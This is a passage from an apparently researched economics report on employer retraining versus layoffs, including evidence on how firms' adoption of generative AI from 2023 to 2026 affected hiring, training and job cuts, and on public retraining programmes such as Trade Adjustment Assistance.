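Little of this was retraining in Cappelli's sense, because Amazon did not aim the pledge at people whose jobs were at risk. Career Choice paid for skills that Amazon had hardly any use for. An employer might still gain from such an offer if it attracts recruits or persuades them to stay until they finish the course. In 2019 the United States had 7.4 million vacancies and 6 million unemployed people, so a warehouse operator had good reason to look for ways to attract workers.

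Amazon later announced that it had trained more than 700,000 employees, over seven times its target. But the target covered only the United States, where Amazon trained 425,000, more than four times the target. That is also more than the 300,000 people Amazon expected to employ in the country in 2019, so the total must include many who joined later. Amazon did not say how long the typical person trained or how many changed jobs. Someone who spent an afternoon on a cloud computing course may count the same as someone who qualified as a nurse. Amazon then promised $2.5 billion, or $50 each, to help prepare 50 million people for the future of work by 2030, most of them outside the company.

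Amazon then cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the eight months to June 2026, while planning to invest a record $200 billion that year (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months*). It dismissed hundreds more people that October in customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). In December it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in its Kindle, books, business sales and human resources teams (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Amazon publishes no running total of its job cuts, so outsiders have to add up the announcements.

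The layoffs show that a company can exceed a training target several times over and still dismiss thousands of people, because the target counted only people trained and came with no promise about jobs. IBM's redeployment in the 1980s had come with such a promise. The layoffs do not show that the courses were bad, since Career Choice and Associate2Tech were for warehouse workers and the cuts were to office jobs.

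### Estimates of how many workers firms could retrain

When AT&T and Amazon made their commitments, consulting firms and business groups were publishing optimistic estimates of retraining. In the most detailed, a 2019 model, the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that employers could profitably retrain only 25% of at-risk American workers. Large companies fund the forum and buy advice on managing staff from the Boston Consulting Group, so both had an interest in retraining looking feasible, which makes the low figure more believable.

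However, this was a calculation that no employer had tested. The model counted a worker as able to move if the two jobs were similar enough on paper. It used no data on whether workers failed courses or turned down jobs in other cities.

Alain Dehaze, the chief executive of the staffing company Adecco, gave a comparison much more favourable to retraining in 2020. He said a new hire could cost up to $100,000 and retraining an existing employee about $35,000. *Lay off the layoffs, experts say* (Morris, 2020) gives no method for either number. If both were right for a typical worker, retraining would pay whenever it had a better than 35% chance of success, and employers would be retraining most of the people they now dismiss. The forum's model implies that retraining would not pay for three workers in four. Dehaze's $100,000 was the top of a range, which probably explains much of the gap, and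 $35,000 would not cover the two years of study and work experience that some of the forum's job moves required.

In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in January 2018, 94% of European executives at larger companies expected retraining to be at least half of their response to skill gaps caused by automation, compared with 62% of Americans. About 35% of the Americans expected mainly or only to hire, against 7% of the Europeans. That difference fits what is known about dismissal costs and unions, but these are intentions, and companies have often not followed through on plans to train. In Pressman's account, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup estimated that 20% of firms were focusing on training their own employees in 2015, and by 2017 more than half said they would. In Britain, training budgets have shrunk since then.

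### A week's training at a Dutch call centre

A company that trains volunteers and then counts their promotions cannot tell what the training did. Choosing trainees by lottery solves this problem. For *The effects of training on own and co-worker productivity*, De Grip and Sauermann (2011) persuaded a mobile phone company in the Netherlands to use a lottery. Managers at its call centre wanted agents to deal with customers faster. They picked 86 of the 179 agents in one department, mostly those with longer service because new recruits often left. The researchers then randomly assigned 37 to train first and the other 49 to train after the trial.

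The course took 38 hours over one week. In half the sessions, agents had coaching or discussed with colleagues what they found difficult. In the other half, they took or listened to real calls with a coach at hand. The call centre's computers recorded how long each agent took per call, which averaged about 4.4 minutes. The system allocated calls at random, so agents could not improve their figures by choosing easy customers.

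Trained agents' performance rose by 10%, according to the September 2011 version of De Grip and Sauermann's paper, making the average call about 24 seconds shorter. Their untrained teammates' performance rose by 0.51% for every additional ten percentage points of the team that took the course, so training half a team raised the other half's performance by about 2.5%. De Grip and Sauermann found no sign that agents had become faster by giving worse service, or that the result came from weaker agents leaving.

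It is less clear whether the course paid for itself. Agents worked 19 hours a week on average, so the 38 hours of training took two weeks of an agent's time. A 10% gain is worth about 1.9 hours a week, so it would have to last 20 weeks to recover that time, before counting the coaches' pay. The trial followed the trained agents for 15 weeks at most. Their colleagues' improvement would shorten the payback period, but if the gain faded after three months, the company would have lost money.

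Another trial suggests that learning from colleagues can have lasting benefits. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, 2020), sales staff asked a randomly chosen partner for advice in structured meetings. Their sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the effect remained 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Paying pairs for their joint results also raised sales, but only for a while.

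Such learning also affects the cost of replacement. *The role of peers in estimating tenure-performance profiles* (De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben, 2016), a study of call-centre agents, found that performance rose by 64% in the first year of employment. New hires therefore start at about 61% of the level they will reach after a year. If they improve steadily, the employer loses roughly ten weeks' output on each one. Newcomers in teams with more experienced colleagues became fully productive in 36% less time. A firm that replaces a whole team at once loses the people who would have taught the replacements, which would help explain why hiring costs per person rise with the number of hires.

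### Sixteen weeks at a Colombian government agency

Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, studied a longer course at an investigative agency of the Colombian government. Its leaders expected its cases to become more numerous and less routine. They had money to train 63 people, so they held a lottery among the 526 frontline workers. The winners had three full days of classes a month from August to December 2018, 120 hours in all, mostly on legal analysis, legal writing and the subject of their own division.

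An independent unit set every employee weekly goals and scored how fully they met them. Before the course, the trained workers averaged 71.9 out of 100 and the others 72.6. Four to six months afterwards, the trained workers averaged 78.5 and the others 72.1. Relative to the others, the trained workers gained about 10%.

The trained workers' managers also improved, from 70.8 to 73.0, although the unit judged them on their own goals and not on their staff's results. Espinosa and Stanton had records of who emailed whom, but not of what the emails said. Trained workers sent managers 74% fewer emails than a year earlier, or about 62% fewer after allowing for a general decline. In surveys, most frontline workers said they mainly contacted superiors to ask for help. The quarter of managers who had heard most from the trained workers before the course improved by 5.5 points, while the quarter who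 had heard least hardly changed. Managers probably got more of their own work done because they had fewer questions to answer.

By a cautious estimate, one point of the managers' improvement came from the training. Managers earn more than twice as much as frontline workers, so their time is worth more in Espinosa and Stanton's model of the agency, and they account for about 45% of the programme's total benefit. That share depends on the model and would be 74% if the training caused all of the managers' improvement. Even at 45%, an employer who measures only the trainees will miss nearly half of the benefit.

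Unlike their counterparts in the Dutch call centre, untrained frontline workers gained little. Some began taking questions to trained colleagues instead of managers, which reduced interruptions for the managers but did not clearly raise the untrained workers' own scores.

Employers often fear that trained workers will leave. By December 2022, 14 of the agency's 526 frontline workers had left, and none of them had taken the course. This could be chance, since there would be about a one in six probability that none of the 14 had been trained even if training had no effect on leaving. Few people left because the agency is prestigious and pays well, and its fixed pay scale meant that it did not have to raise trained workers' wages to keep the benefit of the training. Over the next three years, 57% of the trained workers received a temporary promotion, compared with 28% of the rest. A private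 firm whose competitors wanted the same skills would probably have had to pay its trained workers more or lose some of them.

### Training for a different occupation

In both the call centre and the agency, people learned to do their existing jobs better, and nobody's job was at risk. The trainees already knew the customers, the procedures and their colleagues, so p was high from the start, and T was small at 38 or 120 hours. A switch technician who becomes a data scientist needs far more training and can use less of what they already know. The closest evidence on such moves comes from the bank Bidwell studied, where people promoted into a different part of the organisation did little better than outside hires.

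Neither employer compared its trainees with new hires who already had the skills, although a firm chooses between the two when technology changes a job. Testing that choice would require workers whose jobs were ending, a lottery for places on a long course, and records of what happened to the winners and losers, including those who left. AT&T had 100,000 such workers, who were far more interested in some courses than others, and it let them choose for themselves. That may have been fairer to the employees, but it left no comparison group for those who retrained.

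## What firms that adopt generative AI have done with their staff, 2023 to 2026

Most firms that adopted generative AI between 2023 and 2026 seem to have kept their staff. In a 2026 survey around New York, about a third of the service firms using AI had trained workers because of it, and one in 25 had laid anyone off. The most careful study of a single tool, a coding assistant, found that large firms hired fewer beginners after buying it but did not part with noticeably more of their existing programmers. In late 2026, though, employers well outside the technology industry began citing AI as a reason for job cuts.

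### What firms around New York reported

Each August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the US central bank, has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI for more than looking up information, and whether they have changed their workforce as a result. The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, published the latest answers in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) and most of the earlier figures in *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). A dash marks a figure that neither post gives.

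| Answers about the previous six months | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service firms using AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Manufacturers using AI | 16% | 26% | 51% |
| Service firms using AI that laid off workers because of it | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Service firms using AI that hired fewer workers because of it | not asked | 12% | about 15% |
| Service firms using AI that hired more workers because of it | – | 11% | about 13% |
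| Service firms using AI that retrained workers because of it | – | just over a third | just over a third |

Among all service firms, including those that do not use AI, about 2.5% had laid people off because of AI in 2024, 0.4% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. So few firms reported layoffs that a few answers can change these percentages a lot. No manufacturer reported a layoff because of AI in any of the three years.

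Firms also predicted layoffs more often than they later reported them. In both 2024 and 2025, about 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. A year later, 1% and 4%, respectively, said they had done so. The predictions covered the first six months of the year between surveys and the later answers covered the last six, but the gap is large both times. This makes managers' plans for AI weak evidence of what they will do.

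The bank's survey counts firms rather than workers, so a consultancy that dismissed one assistant counts the same as an insurer that dismissed 500 clerks. The region it covers has many banks and law firms, which makes it untypical of the country. The survey's strength is that the bank has asked the same kinds of business nearly the same questions for three years.

### Training for the job people already have

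The New York Fed's economists conclude that firms are much more likely to retrain their workers than to replace them with AI. But answers to their follow-up question show that "retraining" usually meant less than Cappelli's definition requires. Most of the firms were helping employees do their current jobs better, and few were preparing them for different ones. They taught staff how to use chatbots, write better prompts, automate repetitive tasks, and use AI programs made for particular jobs, such as marketing. Many also taught staff to check what the software produced and not to enter confidential data. Some hired consultants to run workshops, while others had employees share what they had learned.

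This training teaches workers to use AI tools. A half-day workshop for someone earning $50,000 a year costs about $100 in working time, so a firm has little reason to consider whether replacing the worker would be cheaper. A third of firms trained workers and 4% dismissed them, but this compares a short course for people whose jobs were mostly safe with the loss of a job. Some of the training may have been retraining in the stricter sense. One firm had AI handle its incoming and outgoing payments under human supervision, and a payments clerk who learned to supervise the software may have kept a job that would otherwise have been lost. The survey cannot separate such cases from the rest.

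In most firms that adopted AI, few workers used it. The share was 17% at the median service firm and 7% at the median manufacturer. Three-quarters of service firms described their investment as minimal to modest, which could mean just using free software, and only about 5% called it a major strategic investment. Low layoffs at firms that have barely changed how they work are weak evidence of what will happen at firms that change a great deal.

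Roughly a third of the firms that had not adopted AI said they lacked staff with the technical skills to use it well, and about half said AI did not suit their kind of work. A firm that lacks the skills can train its staff, hire someone, or do without AI, much as the German firms put off buying new equipment when they ran short of trainees.

### Using contract dates to measure the effect of a coding assistant

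Surveys depend on managers' judgement of what AI caused. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) instead compares what firms did. It studies GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about the firm's existing programs. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the leading service that large firms use to store and review code, and began selling Copilot to firms in January 2023. The study covers 5,414 multinational firms that were already GitHub customers. Together they employ 45 million people, including 38% of the programmers in the United States.

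A simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not would be misleading, because the buyers were larger, employed more technical staff, and had hired much faster during the boom of 2021. Technical hiring also started to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale, while interest rates were rising. When Raymond and Dillon ran the simple comparison, they found that after 2022 the buyers' technical hiring fell by 10% relative to the other firms, and their technical headcount rose by 7%. The comparison would therefore suggest that AI either eliminated jobs or created them, depending on which measure was used.

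The study got around this problem by using the dates of firms' scheduled GitHub contract reviews. In large firms, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve software before programmers can install it, and getting them all together takes effort. They already meet for the contract review, so it was an easy time to consider Copilot as well. A firm with a review in March 2023 had that opportunity six months before a firm with one in September. The firms had set the dates before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to how many programmers a firm was planning to hire.

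In the months before their review, about 4% of the firms still without Copilot bought it each month. That rate did not climb as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. A year later, firms that had reached their review were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers (people who build, test, secure or support software) a month.

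That 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, most of which would have made the same decision about Copilot without a review. To find the effect of Copilot itself, the economists divided the fall in hiring by the rise in adoption. If 20 of every 100 reviewed firms bought Copilot only because of the review, and the review made no difference to the other 80, then those 20 must account for the whole fall, and their hiring must have dropped about five times as much as the average. The exact calculation, which uses logarithms, gives a fall of 34% in monthly hiring, or 29% in quarterly hiring.

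The 29% estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, because errors in measuring adoption add to errors in measuring hiring. The 7.6% estimate is somewhat firmer. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it fell at the firms that changed their minds.

The method also assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot, but a firm might reset its hiring budget at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon tested this using reviews from before Copilot went on sale and found no effect on technical hiring. Hiring of accountants, whom nearly all the firms employ and whose work general AI tools can also affect, did not fall after a review, which makes a company-wide hiring freeze an unlikely explanation. Firms with early reviews were somewhat larger than the rest, but allowing for size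 and industry hardly changed the results.

### Fewer beginners, and no more departures than before

Most of the changes after a review came through recruitment. In the table, "all reviewed firms" is the average across every firm that had reached its review, and "induced adopters" are the firms that bought Copilot because of the review. The effects on induced adopters are naturally larger.

| About a year after the contract review | Change | Measured for |
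|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 7.6% fewer | all reviewed firms |
| Technical hires | 29% fewer (wide margin of error) | induced adopters |
| Open technical vacancies | 14% fewer | all reviewed firms |
| Technical workers leaving | no clear change | all reviewed firms |
| Technical headcount | no clear change | all reviewed firms |
| Hires of junior software engineers | about 40% fewer | induced adopters |
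| Hires of experienced software engineers | no clear change | induced adopters |
| Experienced software engineers hired from outside | 13% fewer | all reviewed firms |
| Experienced software engineer posts filled from inside | no clear change | all reviewed firms |

The firms advertised fewer jobs. Vacancies stayed open for as long as before, so the firms were not struggling to find people with new AI skills.

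The result on departures is good news for programmers who already had jobs, but the estimates rule out only a rise of more than about 12%, so a smaller one is possible. The records also combine resignations with dismissals. If fewer people resigned because other firms were hiring less, a firm could have dismissed a few more without changing the total.

Headcount hardly changed because hiring is small compared with the existing staff. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. The shortfall would have to continue for about two years before the study could reliably detect it in headcount.

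To see which jobs accounted for the fall, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and correcting code. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers, 15% for cybersecurity engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware. Hiring fell for beginners in jobs with a lot of coding. It did not fall for beginners overall, and across all experience levels it did not fall more in jobs with more coding. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits started in the four roles with the most coding. The study's hiring estimates imply that adoption reduced this share to 52%.

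Copilot reduces the labour a firm needs for a given amount of software work, but it also makes programming cheaper, which can lead the firm to take on more of it. If output per person rises by 25% and the firm takes on 10% more software work, it needs 1.10/1.25 = 0.88 of the labour it had, or 12% less. If it takes on 30% more work, it needs 4% more labour. Extra software work should benefit junior and senior programmers alike, so it cannot explain why only junior hiring fell. A more likely explanation is that the two groups do different work. Beginners often get well-defined pieces of code to write, which an experienced engineer can now hand to Copilot. The engineer also decides how the whole system should fit together and is responsible for the result.

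The least experienced workers had gained the most in earlier experiments with generative AI, which raised hopes that firms would want more of them. But a tool that makes each beginner more productive can also reduce the number of beginners a firm needs, or let senior workers do without them. The pattern resembles what happened when German factories adopted robots, where existing workers stayed but fewer young people got entry-level jobs.

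Copilot explains only part of the slump in technical hiring. Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's quarterly technical hires fell from 55 to 39. Copilot accounts for 19% of that fall if it reduced hiring only at firms that adopted it because of a review, and 51% if it had the same effect on every firm that adopted it. Higher interest rates and the correction of over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain much of the rest.

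Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and Raymond has held a Microsoft fellowship. The finding that firms did not lay people off suits Microsoft's interests, unlike the finding on beginners.

The employment records end in June 2025. Until then Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, and a programmer directed every step. Versions of rival assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor for large firms only went on sale in the second half of 2025. Since then coding agents, which carry out a whole task from a written instruction, have spread widely. The effect on experienced engineers could therefore be larger now than this study found. The effect on beginners could be smaller, if firms had cut recruitment in 2023 and 2024 because they expected more from the tools than they got. The same method would also work for studying agents, because software companies sell them through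 scheduled contract reviews too.

### Hiring people who have done it before

Firms that bought Copilot became choosier about the experienced engineers they recruited. In the third and fourth quarters after the review, new recruits to experienced software engineering jobs were about 1.3 years further past their first degree than they would otherwise have been, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Outside hiring fell but the number of posts filled from inside did not, which suggests that knowing the firm's own systems had become relatively more valuable. That should make retraining more attractive, but it does not show that the firms retrained anybody, because the records list job moves and not courses, and an engineer can change teams without taking a course.

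Firms that build their own AI systems have behaved differently, at least in the previous wave of the technology. In *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, Hobler (2025) studied predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast things such as demand or fraud and was the main kind that firms adopted in the 2010s. Using LinkedIn profiles, Hobler counted an American firm as an adopter from the first year it employed someone whose job title or description mentioned AI, then examined where such firms' other recruits came from.

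In the year a firm adopted AI, its tendency to hire from earlier adopters rather than from other firms rose by about 15%. The increase later peaked at about 25%. Managers and directors accounted for the initial increase, while hiring of junior staff from earlier adopters did not clearly rise until after four years. Hobler thinks that new adopters wanted people who knew which projects had failed elsewhere. This knowledge is hard to teach in a course because nobody in the firm has it yet. The pattern held when he left out the first AI specialists each firm hired, whose arrival marked the firm as an adopter.

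This is a correlation, and the method of identifying adopters may miss some firms, such as one that taught its own analysts to use predictive AI without changing their titles or job descriptions. Hobler also built a mathematical model of the labour market and fitted it to these figures. In the model, only about 5% of early adoption happens without outside hiring. That number depends on the model's assumptions, including the assumption that experience with a technology passes between firms mainly when workers move. When he gave the model the lower job mobility typical of Europe, the technology took two-thirds longer to reach half of all firms.

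Generative AI demands less of most users, since anyone can type a question into a chatbot. The New York firms could therefore train most of their staff in a few hours, though 13% of the service firms also hired more people because of AI. Firms probably teach most employees to use the systems and hire a few specialists to set them up. Weinberg's insurers did something similar in the 1950s, but found most of their specialists inside the company.

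### Training and apprenticeships in German firms

*AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (Muehlemann, 2024) used a survey of German workplaces from 2019 to 2021 and found that those adopting AI became about four percentage points less likely to offer further training to their existing staff. Small and medium-sized adopters also hired a larger share of highly skilled people, so it looked like firms were replacing workers instead of retraining them. A journal version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Muehlemann, 2025), added two more years of data, and the main result reversed. Adopters became about four percentage points more likely to offer further training, and there was no clear change in how many people they hired, how skilled those recruits were, or how many people left.

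The later version deserves more weight. The draft's three years included the worst of the pandemic, when training fell sharply across firms. Among firms without AI, the share offering further training fell from 69% in 2019 to 50% in 2021. The journal version also uses a method designed for firms that adopt at different times, and checks that adopters and other firms had followed similar trends before adoption. But it only counts firms that kept using AI, and almost 10% of large German firms stopped in 2023 alone. Firms that persist may be better managed and more willing to train, and Muehlemann does not treat the results as proof that AI caused the change.

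By the third year after adoption, the share of trainees who did highly skilled work had risen by 9.5 percentage points. If the jobs that AI can take over are the simpler ones, the firms gave the extra training to the workers who needed it least to keep their jobs.

In a German survey, AI adopters that took apprentices hired about 14% more of them than they otherwise would have. The survey asked about machine learning and pattern recognition, for example in maintenance or marketing, and most of its answers predate ChatGPT. It covers different technologies from the American study of junior programmers, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. German apprentices are also cheap to teach, partly because the state pays for their schooling, and firms can add new material to their training.

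It is too early to say whether generative AI has changed this. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 increased their apprentice numbers by about a third, more than any earlier group of adopters, and Muehlemann suggests that language models may be the reason. But in the same year, the share of AI-using firms that offered apprenticeships dropped from 34% to 12%. The survey includes fewer than 250 AI-using firms in any year, so either result could be due to chance.

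### What German employers plan for beginners

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers, who employ clerks and assistants, to test whether employers would plan differently if they knew how much of the work software could do. The researchers showed a random subset of the advisers an official estimate of the share of core tasks in each job that a computer could already perform. The estimate was 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants and 62% for the advisers themselves, much higher than most had guessed.

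The advisers who saw the figures did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, or their job advertisements. They became more likely to plan further training, though this was only an intention, and they expected new work in checking compliance and in using AI. They also expected higher profits but hardly any increase in pay. German rules fix most of what advisers can charge, so the extra profit would have to come from each clerk serving more clients. That makes the clerks worth keeping as long as clients keep coming. Tax clerks had also been scarce for years, so R was high.

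In a larger experiment in the summer of 2026, reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and information services about hiring beginners. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners normally do. For half the firms, the work consisted of standard tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. For the others, it consisted of tasks that needed judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing individual advice. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

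The average was 3.2 for standard tasks, slightly above the middle of the scale, and about half a point lower for tasks needing judgement. Managers rated the importance of having a person check the AI's work at 4.3 out of 5 for standard tasks, and higher for tasks needing judgement. This fits the American finding that junior hiring fell in coding jobs but not in other technical jobs, so the work beginners do seems to matter more than their inexperience.

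Before reading about the imaginary tasks, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hire fewer | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Hire more | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more experienced people to supervise the AI. But far more managers expected to hire fewer experienced people than expected to hire more, though the outlook for beginners was worse.

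The study includes about one in eight of the firms that received the questionnaire, and large firms are over-represented. The answers describe intentions, which the New York surveys give good reason to discount. The question also left out a third option, teaching existing staff to take on the extra work with AI.

Both this study and Raymond and Dillon's raise a problem that individual firms have little reason to solve. People become experienced by doing the simple work first. A firm that stops hiring beginners can still recruit experienced workers for some years, as long as other firms are training them. Small American manufacturers once relied on larger firms for trained workers in the same way.

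### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October and the most for any November since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers, including consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, blamed AI for 28% of these cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

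According to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, so employers attributed a larger share of them to AI.

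These numbers cannot show how many people AI has displaced. They record announcements, some of which concern plans that are years away. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its supply-chain staff through automation by 2030, and a firm with that much time can make many of the cuts by not replacing people who leave. The numbers also rely on the reasons employers give, and shareholders may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is selling less. A company may also cut staff to pay for computing equipment, even though no software has taken over their work.

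A sixteenfold rise in one month reflects a few large announcements, since neither the technology nor firms' use of it can have changed that fast. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a more useful test from Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast, under which a firm that blames AI for layoffs must name the work that AI changes. An insurer that can identify the claims its software now processes has a better case than one that only mentions "AI efficiency" in a press release.

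The 142,393 announced cuts are also a small share of employment, at fewer than one in every 1,000 American jobs. Official figures for November showed a net loss of 6,000 jobs, where forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A weak month for employment has many possible causes, and the announced cuts would explain little of it even if all of them were due to AI.

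In another respect, the Challenger figures probably understate the effect. Firms make no announcement when they hire 16 fewer programmers in a year or let their customer service staff shrink as people resign. If AI mainly reduces recruitment, as the Copilot study suggests, most of the people it affects will never be counted in layoffs. The figures also don't show whether a firm hired others to replace the workers it dismissed, or offered those workers a training course first.

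### Workers a company said it could not retrain

Accenture, a consulting company with almost 780,000 employees, was unusually open about choosing between retraining and dismissing workers. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that the company was quickly dismissing people who, in its experience, could not feasibly be retrained in the skills it needed. She also said that it had taught the basics of generative AI to more than half a million employees and expected to employ more people the following year.

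This is a clear case of churning, even though Accenture trains its staff on an enormous scale. Nearly all of that training was tool training. Turning a specialist in an old software system into an AI engineer takes months, and a consultant on a long course brings in no fees, so T is high. Accenture also recruits all the time, so it can replace people more cheaply than most firms. If its managers were also right that p was low for these employees, the dismissals follow from the break-even condition. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because they do not know how many of the dismissed employees had tried a course and failed.

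Some employers replaced people with AI and then found they still needed them. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an automated voice assistant had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union disputed this before the national workplace tribunal and said calls were increasing. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged the need for the jobs and let the staff stay. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again.

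An employer loses little by reversing job cuts before anyone has left. After dismissing staff, it has to pay the full cost of replacing them with people who do not know its customers. When a firm is unsure what the software can do, this risk makes waiting, or letting staff numbers fall through resignations, more attractive.

Two large research companies expect more such reversals. Gartner predicted in March 2025 that by 2027 half of the organisations planning to cut customer service staff sharply because of AI would abandon those plans. Forrester predicted later that year that employers would quietly refill half of the jobs they had cut because of AI, often abroad or at lower pay. These are forecasts rather than counts of people rehired, and both companies sell advice to employers. AI systems have improved a great deal since the forecasts were made, so a firm that had to refill a customer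 service job in 2025 may be able to automate it in 2027.

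## Public retraining and the prospects of workers displaced by AI

When an employer dismisses a long-serving worker, the worker bears most of the cost, which can last for decades. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan showed this in 1993 using the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years at one firm. The workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs and dropped sharply when they lost them. Several years later, their earnings were still about 25% lower than they would otherwise have been.

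In a later paper for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington, the same economists estimated that long-serving workers typically lose 15% to 25% of earnings every year until retirement, or about $220,000 in all. Workers lose less if they find similar jobs and much more if they have to change industry or occupation.

The break-even condition leaves out nearly all of the worker's loss. In the invented example, the employer compares a $21,000 course with a $35,000 replacement cost, of which only the $10,000 in severance goes to the worker. If the course had a 50% chance of success, the employer would save money by replacing the worker. But if success prevented a $220,000 loss to the worker, the course would be worth $110,000 to them on average.

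*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), by the same three economists, attributes most of the loss to lower pay in the next job rather than to time spent unemployed. Unemployment insurance does not cover lower pay. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a US survey from January 2024 to compare displaced workers of different ages.

| Age | Typical weekly pay in the new job, as a share of the old | Share who had left the labour force, among those no longer unemployed |
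|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 95% | 4% |
| 35 to 54 | 92% | 6% |
| 55 to 67 | 74% | 18% |

These losses look smaller than those in the Pennsylvania study, partly because the survey includes people who had held their jobs only briefly. The survey also compares new pay with old pay, so it leaves out the raises people would have received if they had stayed.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the longest-running American program for workers displaced by a particular economic change. Congress created it in 1962, the same year as the Manpower Development and Training Act. In its later form, it offered free training and up to 130 weeks of allowance payments to workers who lost their jobs to imports or to a plant's move abroad, but not to workers replaced by machines.

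The trade adjustment programme often failed to reach the people it was meant for. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

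The two main evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree. For the first, the research company Mathematica and its partners matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance, and interviewed both groups over about four years. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, reported that participants worked and earned less than the comparison group at first, when many were in training. By the fourth year they were about as likely to have a job, but they still earned less. Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, put the net loss to society at about $54,000 per participant.

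For the second, Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used differences in leniency among the government investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Groups were assigned to investigators almost at random. If one investigator approves 80 applications in 100 and another approves 60, any difference between their workers must come from the 20 extra approvals. The Copilot study applied the same reasoning to contract dates.

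Hyman followed 300,000 workers using records that link employers and employees. Workers whose applications were approved gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications had failed. They were more likely to be employed and earned more when they were, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years.

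Much of the disagreement is about how long to track workers' earnings. If a worker trains for two years and earns more for the next six, the training will look like a failure in a study that counts earnings only through the fourth year. The participants in Mathematica's study also finished their courses around the 2007–2009 recession, when few employers were hiring. The comparison groups differ too. People who expect trouble finding work have more reason to enrol, and matching on age, schooling and past pay doesn't capture those expectations.

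Hyman's method handles that last problem better, so his estimate is probably closer to the truth. But it applies to borderline cases, and workers with an obvious claim might have gained more or less. Even a $50,000 gain would offset less than a quarter of a $220,000 loss.

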